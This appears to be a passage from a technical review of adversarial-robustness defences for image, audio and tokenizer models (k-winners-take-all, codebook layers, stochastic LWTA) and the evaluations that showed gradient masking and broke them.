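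One switch has little effect among 6,500 winners, but larger perturbations cause many switches. If each value in the same idealised layer changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 46 winners drop out and as many losers replace them. The layer's values move by 2.6 in total and its output by about 12, nearly five times as far. When the changes are a hundred times smaller, the output moves nearly fifty times as far as the values. The amplification factor grows as the perturbation shrinks, so the layer magnifies small changes instead of absorbing them.

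### Two theorems about wide layers

Xiao and colleagues proved a version of this for a single layer before training, with random Gaussian weights and no constant terms. In such a layer, multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't change which units win, because it scales every unit's value equally. Only the sideways part of a change matters, meaning the part perpendicular to the input. Let $m$ be the number of input values, $l$ the number of units, and β the squared length of the sideways change relative to that of the input. Their first theorem is that if

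$$l \ge C \cdot \frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$$

for a large enough constant $C$, then with high probability *every* input at least that far to the side has a different set of winners. All the inputs that share a set of winners therefore lie in a narrow cone, and the cone gets narrower as the layer gets wider.

The layer is linear within each cone. A network of such layers is therefore piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, but a ReLU network is continuous, while the output of a k-WTA network generally jumps at the boundaries between pieces.

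The theorem establishes the trend but is of little use for layers of realistic size. For CIFAR-10 images, with γ = 0.1 and a sideways change of 10% of the image's length, the condition requires about 46 million units even if $C$ were 1, and the proof uses a much larger constant. But the condition is only sufficient, not necessary, and the gap of 0.00009 suggests that switches are dense in far narrower layers.

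Frequent jumps in the output need not prevent training, because training changes the weights and not the inputs. By the second theorem, if no two training examples point in the same direction and the layer is wide enough, then with high probability no two of them share a winning unit. Each example would then have its own weights, which training could adjust without disturbing the other examples.

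The networks Xiao and colleagues trained can't give every image a separate set of winners. The formal theorem keeps $k$ fixed as the layer widens, whereas they fix the share of units that win, γ. With γ = 0.1, each image uses a tenth of the units, so at most ten images could have sets that don't overlap, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. They acknowledge that in practice the sets overlap and are only weakly correlated.

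Their other explanation is more convincing. A small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few examples, and the training loss averages over all of them, so the individual jumps barely affect it. They plotted the loss of a k-WTA ResNet-18 as its weights changed during training and found it largely smooth. Training became slow when γ was 0.2 or less, so they started with more winners and reduced the number in small steps.

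### Sensitive, or hard to attack?

Xiao and colleagues use the dense jumps as the defence. A gradient describes only the linear piece on which the input lies, and a PGD step usually lands on a different piece, where that gradient is no longer informative. They aimed to design a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated", which is deliberate gradient masking.

The jumps make gradients less useful to an attacker, but they also allow tiny changes to the input to cause large changes inside the network, and they rule out any certificate based on a Lipschitz constant. In their inventors' tests, k-WTA networks achieved high accuracy against gradient attacks, but one would expect this whether or not the networks are any harder to fool.

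Dense jumps don't prove that small perturbations change the label. To change it, the jumps have to add up to more than the highest class score's lead over the second highest, and many of them may cancel out. But an attacker can try many random perturbations and keep the most successful, which requires no gradients. If every tiny step leads to a different linear piece, each attempt gives a somewhat different output, and the attacker needs only one that changes the label.

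### Rounding the input

A classifier can also apply hard selection to the input pixels, for example by rounding MNIST digits to pure black and white. The intuitive argument that hard selection removes small perturbations holds here, because nearly all the pixels are far from the 0.5 threshold.

Photographs have pixels at every level of brightness. Suppose we round each colour value to one of eight evenly spaced levels, 0.143 apart, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, or 0.031. If the values are spread evenly, 44% of them are close enough to a rounding threshold for the attacker to push them over. Each value pushed over moves by 0.143, more than four times the most the attacker can change a value directly. Rounding removes the perturbation from the other 56%, but the attacker can choose which of the 1,300 or so reachable values to push over.

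Several defences from 2018 and 2019 discretized the input in more elaborate ways. As Xiao and colleagues recount, Athalye and colleagues showed that attackers can get past such defences with BPDA.

### Codebook layers

A codebook layer does the same to vectors. It stores a list of reference vectors called codewords, $e_1, \dots, e_K$, and replaces each vector $h$ that the network computes by the closest one:

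$$h \;\mapsto\; e_{q}, \qquad q = \arg\min_k \lVert h - e_k \rVert.$$

This layer uses the nearest-prototype rule, with the same Voronoi cells, but the codewords have no class labels and later layers process the chosen codeword. The output stays the same as long as $h$ stays within a cell. With codewords at 0 and 1 and $h = 0.2$, the hypothesis margin is $(0.8 - 0.2)/2 = 0.3$, and moving $h$ by less than that does not change the output. But if $h$ moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the output moves from 0 to 1, which is fifty times as far.

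Codebook layers are common in image tokenizers, which turn an image into a short sequence of codewords, or tokens, for other models to read in place of pixels. If hard assignment gave protection by itself, these systems should be robust. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* with AutoAttack, using BPDA to carry gradients through the codebook. The accuracy of a classifier built on the tokenizer UniTok fell from 67.3% on clean ImageNet images to zero at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

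The images lie close to many switches. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) added random noise to medical images. Noise of up to 2/255 changed 28% of the tokens, and noise of up to 8/255 changed 75%.

Changed tokens are not the main problem, though. The random noise hardly affected the answers of LLaVA-Med, which answers questions about medical images that it reads through the tokenizer MedITok. Bhagwatkar and colleagues likewise found that at 4/255, even their unsuccessful attacks on another tokenizer, TiTok, changed about 125 of its 128 tokens on average.

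Loughzali and colleagues separated the two effects with a pair of attacks. Both push each vector towards the border with a neighbouring cell, but one stops once the token has changed and the other keeps going. The table gives the results for MedITok at 2/255, averaged over chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. AUC is the chance that a classifier reading the tokens scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

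| Attack | Tokens changed | Distance moved before the codebook | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0.919 |
| Stops at the border | 99.3% | 21.6 | 0.868 |
| Keeps pushing | 98.6% | 50.2 | 0.239 |

Both attacks changed nearly every token, but only the one that moved the vectors far did serious damage. On LLaVA-Med, at a perturbation size of 8/255, 1% of the previously correct answers about image type and body region stayed correct under the attack that kept moving the vectors, compared with 98% under the one that stopped sooner.

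A likely explanation is that neighbouring codewords have similar effects on the layers that follow, so a jump to the next cell changes little. If so, the jumps are a smaller weakness than the continuity argument suggests. The larger weakness is the network in front of the codebook, which turns a change of 2/255 per pixel into a move across many cells. The same stretching undermined prototypes placed on deep embeddings. A codebook can't undo it because it absorbs only movements smaller than a cell.

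Bhagwatkar and colleagues improved robustness without changing the codebook. They adversarially trained the encoder, the network that computes the vectors, to keep those vectors stable under attack. With training perturbations of up to 8/255, UniTok's ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 rose from zero to 40.3%, while its clean accuracy fell to 58.3%.

They also report that TiTok encoders trained this way kept all 128 tokens unchanged under an attack that moves the vectors without using class labels. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, however, some tokens must have changed, because the accuracy of a classifier using the same kind of encoder fell from 89.6% to 69.0% on Imagenette.

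### Codebooks as a defence

Some researchers add codebooks as a defence. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) passed speech through a neural audio codec before a speech recogniser transcribed it. Such a codec uses several codebooks in sequence, each encoding what the previous ones left over. A codec with only a few codebooks distorts the speech, but one with many preserves the perturbation too.

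With no defence, a small perturbation raised the share of words that the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed wrongly from 5% to 38%. A codec with six codebooks reduced this to about 11%, while MP3 compression reduced it only to 20%. Intermediate numbers of codebooks seemed to work best.

But this attack had ignored the codec. Prescott and colleagues next tried BPDA, treating the codec as if it passed its input through unchanged, and found that this can still overstate robustness, because it ignores how the codebook chooses. Their third attack replaces the hard choice, during the search only, by a weighted average of all the codewords, with weights

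$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h - e_j \rVert^2/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(-\lVert h - e_i \rVert^2/\tau)}.$$

With codewords at 0 and 1 and $h = 0.4$, the hard choice gives 0 and a gradient of zero. The average gives 0.45 for τ = 1 and 0.12 for τ = 0.1, and it changes smoothly with $h$, so the attacker can tell which direction the neighbouring codeword is in. The attack gradually lowers τ to bring the average closer to the hard choice. Prescott and colleagues then tested the perturbation on the real codec, and most of the advantage of intermediate depths disappeared. They used one fixed schedule for τ throughout, so a tuned attack might do more damage.

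Loughzali and colleagues found a sharper drop in performance on medical images. They fine-tuned the encoder, the decoder (which turns tokens back into an image) or both, and measured AUC on the reconstructed images. AUC was between 0.858 and 0.996 before the attack was adapted to the defence, and close to zero afterwards for every tokenizer with a learned codebook.

Another of their defences adds random noise before the codeword is chosen and takes a majority vote over repeated choices. Like randomized smoothing, it comes with a certificate, which shows that the answer is stable but not that it is correct. For one tokenizer, the certificate covered at least 98% of the images in two of the datasets, while accuracy was exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

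The most favourable recent result comes from radio. In *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026) trained a network with a codebook layer in the middle to recognise six kinds of radio signal. The layer reduces each signal to 64 choices among 128 codewords, or 448 bits, about 1/146 of its original size. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the network kept about 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for the same network without the codebook. Clean accuracy was slightly lower with the codebook, at 99.47% compared with 100%.

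Some of this robustness could be real, because six kinds of noise-free signal may resemble MNIST digits more than photographs, with vectors that lie well inside their cells. But Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic report only FGSM and PGD attacks and don't describe how either gets a gradient through the codebook. Their layer also picks codewords partly at random during classification, which makes gradients noisier. An attack like Prescott and colleagues', averaged over many random codeword choices, would show how much of the 90% comes from absorbed perturbations and how much from gradients the attacker couldn't use.

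## The k-winners-take-all defence and its re-examination

A codebook layer hides gradients as a side effect of compressing its input. k-WTA hides them on purpose, and Xiao and colleagues base their case for it on four premises:

1. Adversarial examples can't be eliminated. They cite work suggesting that any highly accurate classifier has some.
2. Following the gradient is by far the most effective way to find them.
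3. A k-WTA network has no gradient worth following, because the winners change within a tiny distance of almost any input.
4. An attacker can't swap in a smooth function for k-WTA, as BPDA does with other awkward components. Xiao and colleagues knew of no suitable function. Since it would have to replace k-WTA in every layer, they also expected its errors to build up until the estimated gradient was useless.

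The argument for the k-winners-take-all defence has only one premise about the network's sensitivity, which is that adversarial examples can't be eliminated, and this abandons the aim of reducing that sensitivity. The other premises are about how an attacker searches for adversarial examples. Even if every premise holds, it follows only that an attacker will have trouble finding these examples, not that there are fewer of them.

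Giving up was premature, because classifiers can differ greatly in how many adversarial examples they have, as the gains from adversarial training show.

The argument about search also depends heavily on the claim that gradient attacks are the strongest. If a gradient-free attack works well, it doesn't matter whether the gradient is useless or a smooth substitute exists.

### The original results

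Xiao and colleagues tested k-WTA mainly on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. They used four white-box attacks: PGD, MIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any of the four, and the accuracy on perturbations made for a different network, VGG-19. In the table, γ is the share of units that win.

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | White-box attacks | Perturbations from VGG-19 |
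| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 91.7% | 3.9% | 66.8% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% | 62.6% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 81.4% | 47.4% | 73.5% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% | 73.4% |

(The paper's own summary column has 4.2% instead of 3.9%, although MIM reached 3.9%.)

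With γ = 0.1, k-WTA appeared to add 13.1 points of robust accuracy under ordinary training and 7.1 under adversarial training, while clean accuracy fell by 3.6 and 4.6 points respectively. Results were similar on two other architectures, with two other kinds of adversarial training, and on photographs of house numbers. On MNIST, the measured robust accuracy of a small network without adversarial training rose from 0% to 62.2% at a perturbation budget of 0.3. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, LWTA with the same share of winners was less robust than k-WTA, reaching 3.7% under ordinary training and 46.6% under adversarial training.

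Reducing γ from 0.2 to about 0.1 raised robust accuracy and barely changed clean accuracy in most of Xiao and colleagues' tests, but below 0.1 both fell sharply. They attribute the peak to two opposing effects. With fewer winners, each switch causes a larger jump, but the switches are farther apart, which exposes more of the gradient. Their plots show the loss becoming spikier as γ shrinks. The measured robustness therefore rose as the loss surface became harder to search, as one would expect if the tests were measuring the attacker's difficulties.

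### The transfer attacks

Masked gradients can make black-box attacks stronger than white-box ones, so Xiao and colleagues checked for this. In every case in the table, the perturbations from VGG-19 did less damage than the white-box attacks. They also tried what they considered the strongest black-box attack, which makes the perturbations on a second copy of the network, trained from a different random start. It reduced the ordinary ReLU network's accuracy to 4.8% but the k-WTA network's only to 71.2%. With adversarial training, the figures were 61.6% and 67.2%.

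This check couldn't have revealed much, because an attacker who trains a second k-WTA network must compute the perturbations from its gradients, which are just as useless as the original's. Transfer attacks are weak even with good gradients. On the adversarially trained ReLU network, the transfer attack left 61.6% accuracy, while the white-box attacks left 43.6%. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can hardly refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy. Xiao and colleagues did not try any black-box attack that queries the k-WTA network itself.

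### What the loss looks like near an image

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released ResNet-18 networks with γ = 0.1. They suspected that the original attacks had stopped too early, because those took only 20 to 40 steps and never restarted from a new random point. So they ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss went up and down without reliably improving, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

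To see why, they moved an image in a random direction and plotted the correct class's lead over its closest rival. The lead stayed roughly constant for a short distance, jumped to a new level, stayed there and jumped again, all within a 0.1% change to the input. Xiao and colleagues' PGD moved each colour value by 0.003 per step, about three times the width of the whole plot. A single step therefore crosses several plateaus, and taking more steps mostly gives the attacker more random tries.

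A simplified example shows how the gradient can point the wrong way wherever it exists, even though the loss has a clear trend. Suppose the loss depends on a single pixel. As the pixel gets brighter, the loss repeatedly falls with a slope of −1 over a distance of 0.001, then jumps up by 0.003. Each repetition raises the loss by a net 0.002, so brightening the pixel by 0.03 raises it by 0.06. But because the gradient is always −1 where it exists, PGD darkens the pixel no matter how many steps it takes.

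An attacker who looks at a wider neighbourhood can see the trend. The loss is 0.12 higher at 0.03 above the starting value than at 0.03 below it, which gives a slope of +2.

### Averaging over the jumps

Tramèr and colleagues' final attack does this in all 3,072 dimensions. At each step it draws 20,000 random perturbations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, in pairs that point in opposite directions, and averages what it learns from them into one direction. Averaging 20,000 independent samples reduces random error by a factor of about 140, so a weak trend can emerge from very noisy data. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. (They give the claimed figure for the latter as 50.0%, not 50.7%.)

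Their paper describes the averaging in two ways. The formula averages the gradients at the noisy copies, but in the text they propose estimating the gradient from differences in the loss, and later call the method a black-box attack. In the one-pixel example, only the estimate from loss differences works, because the jumps don't appear in any gradient and the average of many slopes of −1 is still −1. In a real k-WTA network the slopes differ from piece to piece, so averaging them can also help. The ambiguity doesn't affect the result, because in either case the real network mislabels the perturbed images.

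The premise that no smooth substitute exists may be true, but Tramèr and colleagues didn't need one and left finding one to their readers. They also suggested computing perturbations on a k-WTA network with more winners, which has a smoother loss, and transferring them to the target network.

### Other white-box and query attacks

The most direct evidence against the claim that gradient attacks are the strongest comes from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack. Croce and Hein tested a k-WTA network with a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. The table compares it with a network trained with TRADES and tested at the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

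| Attack | k-WTA | TRADES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.28% | 84.92% |
| PGD variant, cross-entropy loss | 39.99% | 55.28% |
| PGD variant, aimed at each wrong class | 32.34% | 53.10% |
| FAB | 79.28% | 53.45% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 20.44% | 59.43% |
| All four combined | 18.50% | 53.08% |

The Square Attack makes random changes to an image and keeps the best result so far. It was the weakest of the four attacks against the TRADES network but the strongest against the k-WTA network. FAB, which relies on gradients, didn't fool the k-WTA network on any image. When Croce and Hein gave the Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, the k-WTA network's accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%.

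In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) used k-WTA to test a set of automatic checks for faulty evaluations. One check adds random perturbations with an ℓ2 size of at most 0.001 to an image and raises an alarm if the loss changes by 10% or more on average. It raised an alarm on all ten k-WTA images they checked, but not for an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one.

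They also found a software fault. The PGD code in four popular attack libraries returned the last image it reached, even if it had passed through a misclassified one on the way. This matters more for k-WTA than for smooth networks, because an attack that succeeds by chance can just as easily lose its success at the next jump in the network's output. The fault hid a successful attack on 23% of the images, and counting these would have lowered the accuracy measured under the original attack from 67% to 44%.

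Pintor and colleagues then corrected this fault, took more steps, and averaged over 2,000 noisy copies at each step. Accuracy on 100 images fell to 9%, compared with 28% for the better of AutoAttack's two PGD variants. Some of their checks still flagged problems after these changes, so they think the true figure may be even lower. AutoAttack's fixed settings don't help because its gradient attacks still follow the local gradient.

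### Why adversarial training stopped working

The adversarially trained k-WTA network's 0.16% robust accuracy is stronger evidence against k-WTA than the ordinarily trained network's 0%. An ordinarily trained ReLU network also has no robust accuracy at this budget, so replacing ReLU with k-WTA there only reduced clean accuracy somewhat. With adversarial training, the same replacement reduced robust accuracy from 43.6% to 0.16%. The 43.6% came from fairly weak attacks, but it is believable, since Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues measured 48.20% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training.

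Xiao and colleagues had used eight steps of PGD to perturb the training images. This attack gets almost no useful gradient information from a k-WTA network, so the images it produces are far from the worst ones within the perturbation budget. The network learns to classify these images correctly but remains vulnerable to perturbations that a better search would find. Training against one-step FGSM can fail in a similar way because the attack is too crude, whereas PGD normally works and failed here because of the k-WTA architecture.

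Adversarial training lowered the network's clean accuracy, as it usually does, to 78.9%, compared with 89.3% for the same k-WTA design with ordinary training, but the network gained almost no robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute this kind of failure, which they also found in other defences, to the weak training attack. The jumps may also have contributed. They suspected that large swings in the class scores could create adversarial examples in regions that an ordinary network classifies correctly and with confidence. Separating the two causes would require training a k-WTA network against an attack that works on it. The averaged attack evaluates the network about two million times per image, compared with eight times for the attack used in training, so training with it in full would take far too much computation. A version with fewer samples might be feasible. Tramèr and colleagues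 explicitly leave open whether some form of the techniques they broke could still improve robustness.

### Attackers who never see the weights

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether nine defences, including k-WTA, help against weaker attackers without added adversarial training. The attacker makes the perturbations on a small substitute network with four convolutional layers.

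In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on the original CIFAR-10 labels and never queries the target. Under MIM, the strongest of the six attacks tested on the substitute, an undefended ResNet-56 had 38.4% accuracy and the k-WTA version had 38.5%.

In the adaptive version, the attacker sends images to the target and trains the substitute on the labels it returns, so the substitute imitates that particular network. The table shows how accuracy under MIM depends on how much of the training set the attacker has.

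| Share of training images | Undefended | k-WTA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |

The substitute uses ReLU, so its gradients are usable no matter how jagged the target is. Transferring perturbations from the substitute is therefore a better test than transferring them between two k-WTA networks.

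Mahmood and colleagues describe k-WTA as about the same as no defence or slightly worse. They attribute the difference on CIFAR-10 to its clean accuracy, which was 5.3 points lower because of differences between two software libraries. This assessment seems too favourable to k-WTA, since the gap under attack reaches 26 points. But the jumps may not explain the whole gap either. Another defence in the study, an ensemble of three networks, was 11 points below the undefended network in the last row of the table, although its clean accuracy was higher. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, the k-WTA network was 4.8 points below the undefended one under the full-strength attack.

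These results conflict with Xiao and colleagues' transfer test, in which perturbations generated on VGG-19 left the k-WTA network far more accurate than the ReLU network. The two studies used different substitute and target networks, and nobody has isolated which difference matters. At the least, the protection in the original test doesn't hold for transfer attacks in general.

### Replies and later work on sparsity

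Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defences before publishing. All but one team answered, and every team that did acknowledged that the attacks worked. Xiao and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, and no k-WTA defence from 2025 or 2026 seems to have revived the original claim.

Researchers have continued to explore other forms of sparsity. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) classify images using a fixed set of features computed by sparse principal component analysis. Each feature is a weighted sum of only a few pixels. They compared this method with ordinary principal component analysis on MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR, under white-box ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and black-box attacks, and concluded that sparse features can be an effective defence.

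Their argument, unlike the one for k-WTA, is about sensitivity. If a feature is the weighted sum $u \cdot x$, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change it by at most $\varepsilon \lVert u \rVert_1$. Suppose $u$ has Euclidean length 1. If its weight is spread evenly over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, each weight is 1/28 and the largest change is 28ε. If it is spread evenly over only 16 pixels, each weight is 1/4 and the largest change is 4ε. Using fewer pixels doesn't protect a single feature against an ℓ2 attacker, because the largest change is ε in both cases. The pixels are also fixed in advance, whereas k-WTA chooses its winners anew for each input. A small perturbation therefore can't switch pixels in and out, and the features have ordinary gradients for an attacker to follow. The evidence is still limited to two easy tasks.

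Sparsity doesn't always protect a network against attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) studied small artificial networks whose features overlap because the networks must represent more features than they have dimensions. When each feature appeared in fewer inputs, the networks packed more features into each dimension and became easier to attack. The correlation between this packing and vulnerability was about 0.99. The experiment doesn't test k-WTA, because sparsity here means that each feature occurs in few inputs, whereas k-WTA limits how many units in a layer stay active. It still counts against the idea that sparse activity alone makes a network robust.

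## Networks with randomly chosen winners

A k-WTA network always chooses the same winners for the same image. Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, choose them at random. Their networks use LWTA blocks, small groups of units in which only one passes on its value, but the unit with the largest value is only the most likely winner. If the units in a block have values $h_1, \dots, h_U$, unit $u$ wins with probability

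$$p_u = \frac{e^{h_u}}{\sum_i e^{h_i}}.$$

With values of 2 and 1, the block outputs (2, 0) 73% of the time and (0, 1) otherwise. With values of 2 and −3, the first unit wins 99.3% of the time.

A convolutional layer draws a winner separately for each block at each position in the image. With two units per block, as in most of the group's earlier tests, an early layer of their largest network would make about 82,000 draws per image, so the same image takes a different path through the network almost every time.

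In an ordinary LWTA block, the output jumps when one unit's value overtakes another's. In a random block, the output can vary between draws even when the input stays the same, but the winning probabilities change continuously with the input. The network's average output over many draws therefore has no jumps. It can still be very steep, because when the units' values are large, a small change to the input can move a probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

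### Training and prediction

A random draw has no useful gradient, so training replaces it with a soft version. For each unit, the network draws a number $V_u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and computes $g_u = -\log(-\log V_u)$. If the unit with the largest $\log p_u + g_u$ won outright, each unit would win with exactly probability $p_u$. Training instead gives every unit a weight,

$$\xi_u = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_u + g_u)/\tau\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}.$$

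Suppose the probabilities are 73% and 27%, and the random numbers $g_u$ are 0.2 and 0.9. With τ = 0.67, the setting in the group's earlier paper, the weights are 0.61 and 0.39. With τ = 0.1, they are 0.95 and 0.05, which is close to choosing a single winner.

The training loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty for winning probabilities that are far from equal. The penalty discourages the network from settling on fixed winners. Panousis and colleagues combined this with standard PGD adversarial training.

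To make a prediction, the network samples its winners directly. It can average the class scores over several draws, but the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiments used only one. In their earlier paper, Panousis and colleagues averaged five draws and found no improvement from using more.

### The CIFAR-10 results

Panousis and colleagues trained WideResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, at three widths. The table compares their networks with another group's ReLU networks, which had the same architecture and the same kind of adversarial training. The ℓ∞ perturbation budget is 8/255.

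| Width | Clean, ReLU | Clean, random winners | PGD, ReLU | PGD, random winners | AutoAttack, random winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74.04% | 87.00% | 49.24% | 81.87% | 74.71% |
| 5 | 83.95% | 91.88% | 54.36% | 83.40% | 81.22% |
| 10 | 85.41% | 92.26% | 55.78% | 84.30% | 82.60% |

The best competing model that Panousis and colleagues listed had 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points less than their widest network, even though it was trained with additional unlabelled images. Their widest network would still be far ahead today, and even their narrowest exceeds RobustBench's top score of 73.71%. They ran all their experiments on a single graphics card.

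The clean accuracy is also surprising. Adversarial training usually lowers it, but the narrowest network with random winners is 13 points more accurate than its ReLU counterpart. Random winners may prevent much of the accuracy loss that adversarial training causes. PGD may instead have found only weak perturbations during training, as it did with k-WTA, so the network learned from images that were barely adversarial.

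### Expectation over transformation

PGD against a random network gets a different gradient each time, even for the same image. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EoT), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applied to randomized defences. At each step, the attacker runs the network $n$ times with fresh random draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and follows the average gradient:

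$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_r[L(f_r(x), y)] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y).$$

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* recommends computing 20 gradients per step for randomized defences and averages the results over five runs. It leaves out FAB because FAB's perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo them.

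To rule out gradient masking, Panousis and colleagues tested their method with AutoAttack, running its two PGD variants with 20 gradients per step. The widest network's accuracy was 82.55% with cross-entropy and 79.00% with the other loss, which compares the class scores directly. They called the drop negligible and took the results as support for their method. But they reported the two figures separately, so the share of images that withstood both attacks could be lower than 79.00%.

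Panousis and colleagues had described the mechanism differently in their earlier paper, where they plotted the class scores for one image during a PGD attack. The scores of a ReLU network changed steadily, while those of the random network changed slightly and erratically. The group concluded that the attacker was "completely obstructed from successfully exploiting gradient information", which describes gradient masking.

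### Were 20 draws enough?

Averaging 20 independent gradients reduces their random error by a factor of about 4.5. If the true slope for a pixel is a twentieth of the gradient's standard deviation, a single gradient has the right sign 52% of the time, an average of 20 has it 59% of the time, and an average of 1,000 has it 94% of the time. For comparison, Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 samples per step to attack k-WTA.

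Twenty draws may still have been enough. Some of the errors cancel out over PGD's many steps, and the effects of thousands of random choices may also largely cancel within one gradient. Whether 20 were enough depends on how much the gradient varies, which Panousis and colleagues didn't report. Repeating the attack with 200 and 2,000 draws would show whether accuracy keeps falling.

Other randomized defences have looked strong under EoT but failed against stronger attacks. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) studied classifiers that randomly transform each image before classifying it. It found that high gradient variance hinders attackers, and proposed a stronger attack than standard EoT. Against this attack, even a carefully tuned version of the defence had almost no robustness.

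Averaging gradients over more random draws of the network at a single image may still not be enough for an attack if the averaged loss is rough. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, found such roughness in four defences that add random noise inside the network. They averaged gradients over randomly shifted copies of the image as well as over the network's randomness. With 100 steps on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 1.4 to 21.0 percentage points lower than under ordinary PGD. For the strongest of the four defences, it was 37.6% instead of 58.6%.

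Their attack also left a k-WTA network with 30.7% accuracy, though Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of such networks to almost zero, so even these lower figures may be too high. They did not test random LWTA.

### Does the average gradient point the right way?

The EoT formula holds when the random draws don't depend on the image, as when a defence adds noise from a fixed distribution. In a random LWTA network, however, the image determines how likely each unit is to win, so averaging gradients with the drawn winners held fixed leaves out the image's effect on those probabilities, no matter how many draws the attacker uses.

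For example, suppose a block's two units have values 2 and $2 + t$, and the next layer multiplies them by 3 and 1. At $t = 0$ each unit wins half the time, contributing 6 if the first wins and 2 if the second does. With the winner fixed, the output has a slope of 0 in $t$ if the first unit wins and 1 if the second does, so the average slope is +0.5. But raising $t$ also increases the second unit's chance of winning, at a rate of 0.25, and this adds a slope of 0.25 × (2 − 6) = −1. The true slope of the average output is therefore −0.5, so the averaged gradient of +0.5 has the wrong sign.

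An attacker can avoid this error by using the soft weights from training, in which the random numbers $g_u$ don't depend on the image and the gradient passes through the probabilities. Prescott and colleagues used a similar softening to attack hard codebook choices. Panousis and colleagues don't describe how their attacks handled the gradient of the draw, so it's unclear whether this error affected their results.

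The attack's objective also matters. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that detects attacks by adding random noise to an image and checking how much the class scores change. Its inventors had tried PGD with EoT, with little success, and claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. But PGD pushes the classifier towards unusually high confidence in the wrong class, which makes the attack easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the perturbed image's class scores match those of an ordinary image from another class, which reduced detection to 17% for the version with one noise source. Applying EoT to this objective reduced detection to zero.

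The choice of attack loss also affects the results for random LWTA, which differed by 3.55 points between the two losses. Both were standard AutoAttack losses, and the tests with averaging didn't include attacks that target each wrong class in turn.

### What happens when the winners stop being random

The group's earlier paper provides the best available evidence on the role of randomness. It compared several networks on MNIST without adversarial training. Some of these networks also kept or dropped connections at random, with learned probabilities. The attack was PGD with 500 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.3.

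| Network | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 99.2% | 8.2% |
| LWTA, largest value wins | 99.3% | 30.2% |
| LWTA, largest value wins, random connections | 99.4% | 89.0% |
| LWTA, random winners | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| LWTA, random winners and connections | 99.2% | 93.5% |

Competition between units accounts for only a small part of the measured robustness. Either random connections or random winners can raise accuracy to about 90%, even though the two mechanisms are quite different. One would expect this if the randomness were mainly disrupting the attack. Panousis and colleagues don't mention using expectation over transformation (EoT), and they copied their attacks from Verma and Swami, whose own defence Tramèr and colleagues broke.

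The CIFAR-10 results in the same paper look just as suspicious. Without adversarial training, a network with random winners had 86.7% clean accuracy and 80.4% accuracy under PGD at 0.031, where the ReLU version had 7.0%. Training on FGSM perturbations raised the accuracy under PGD only to 81.2%. If the 80.4% were real, replacing the activation function would have produced a more robust network than any of the adversarially trained ones on RobustBench.

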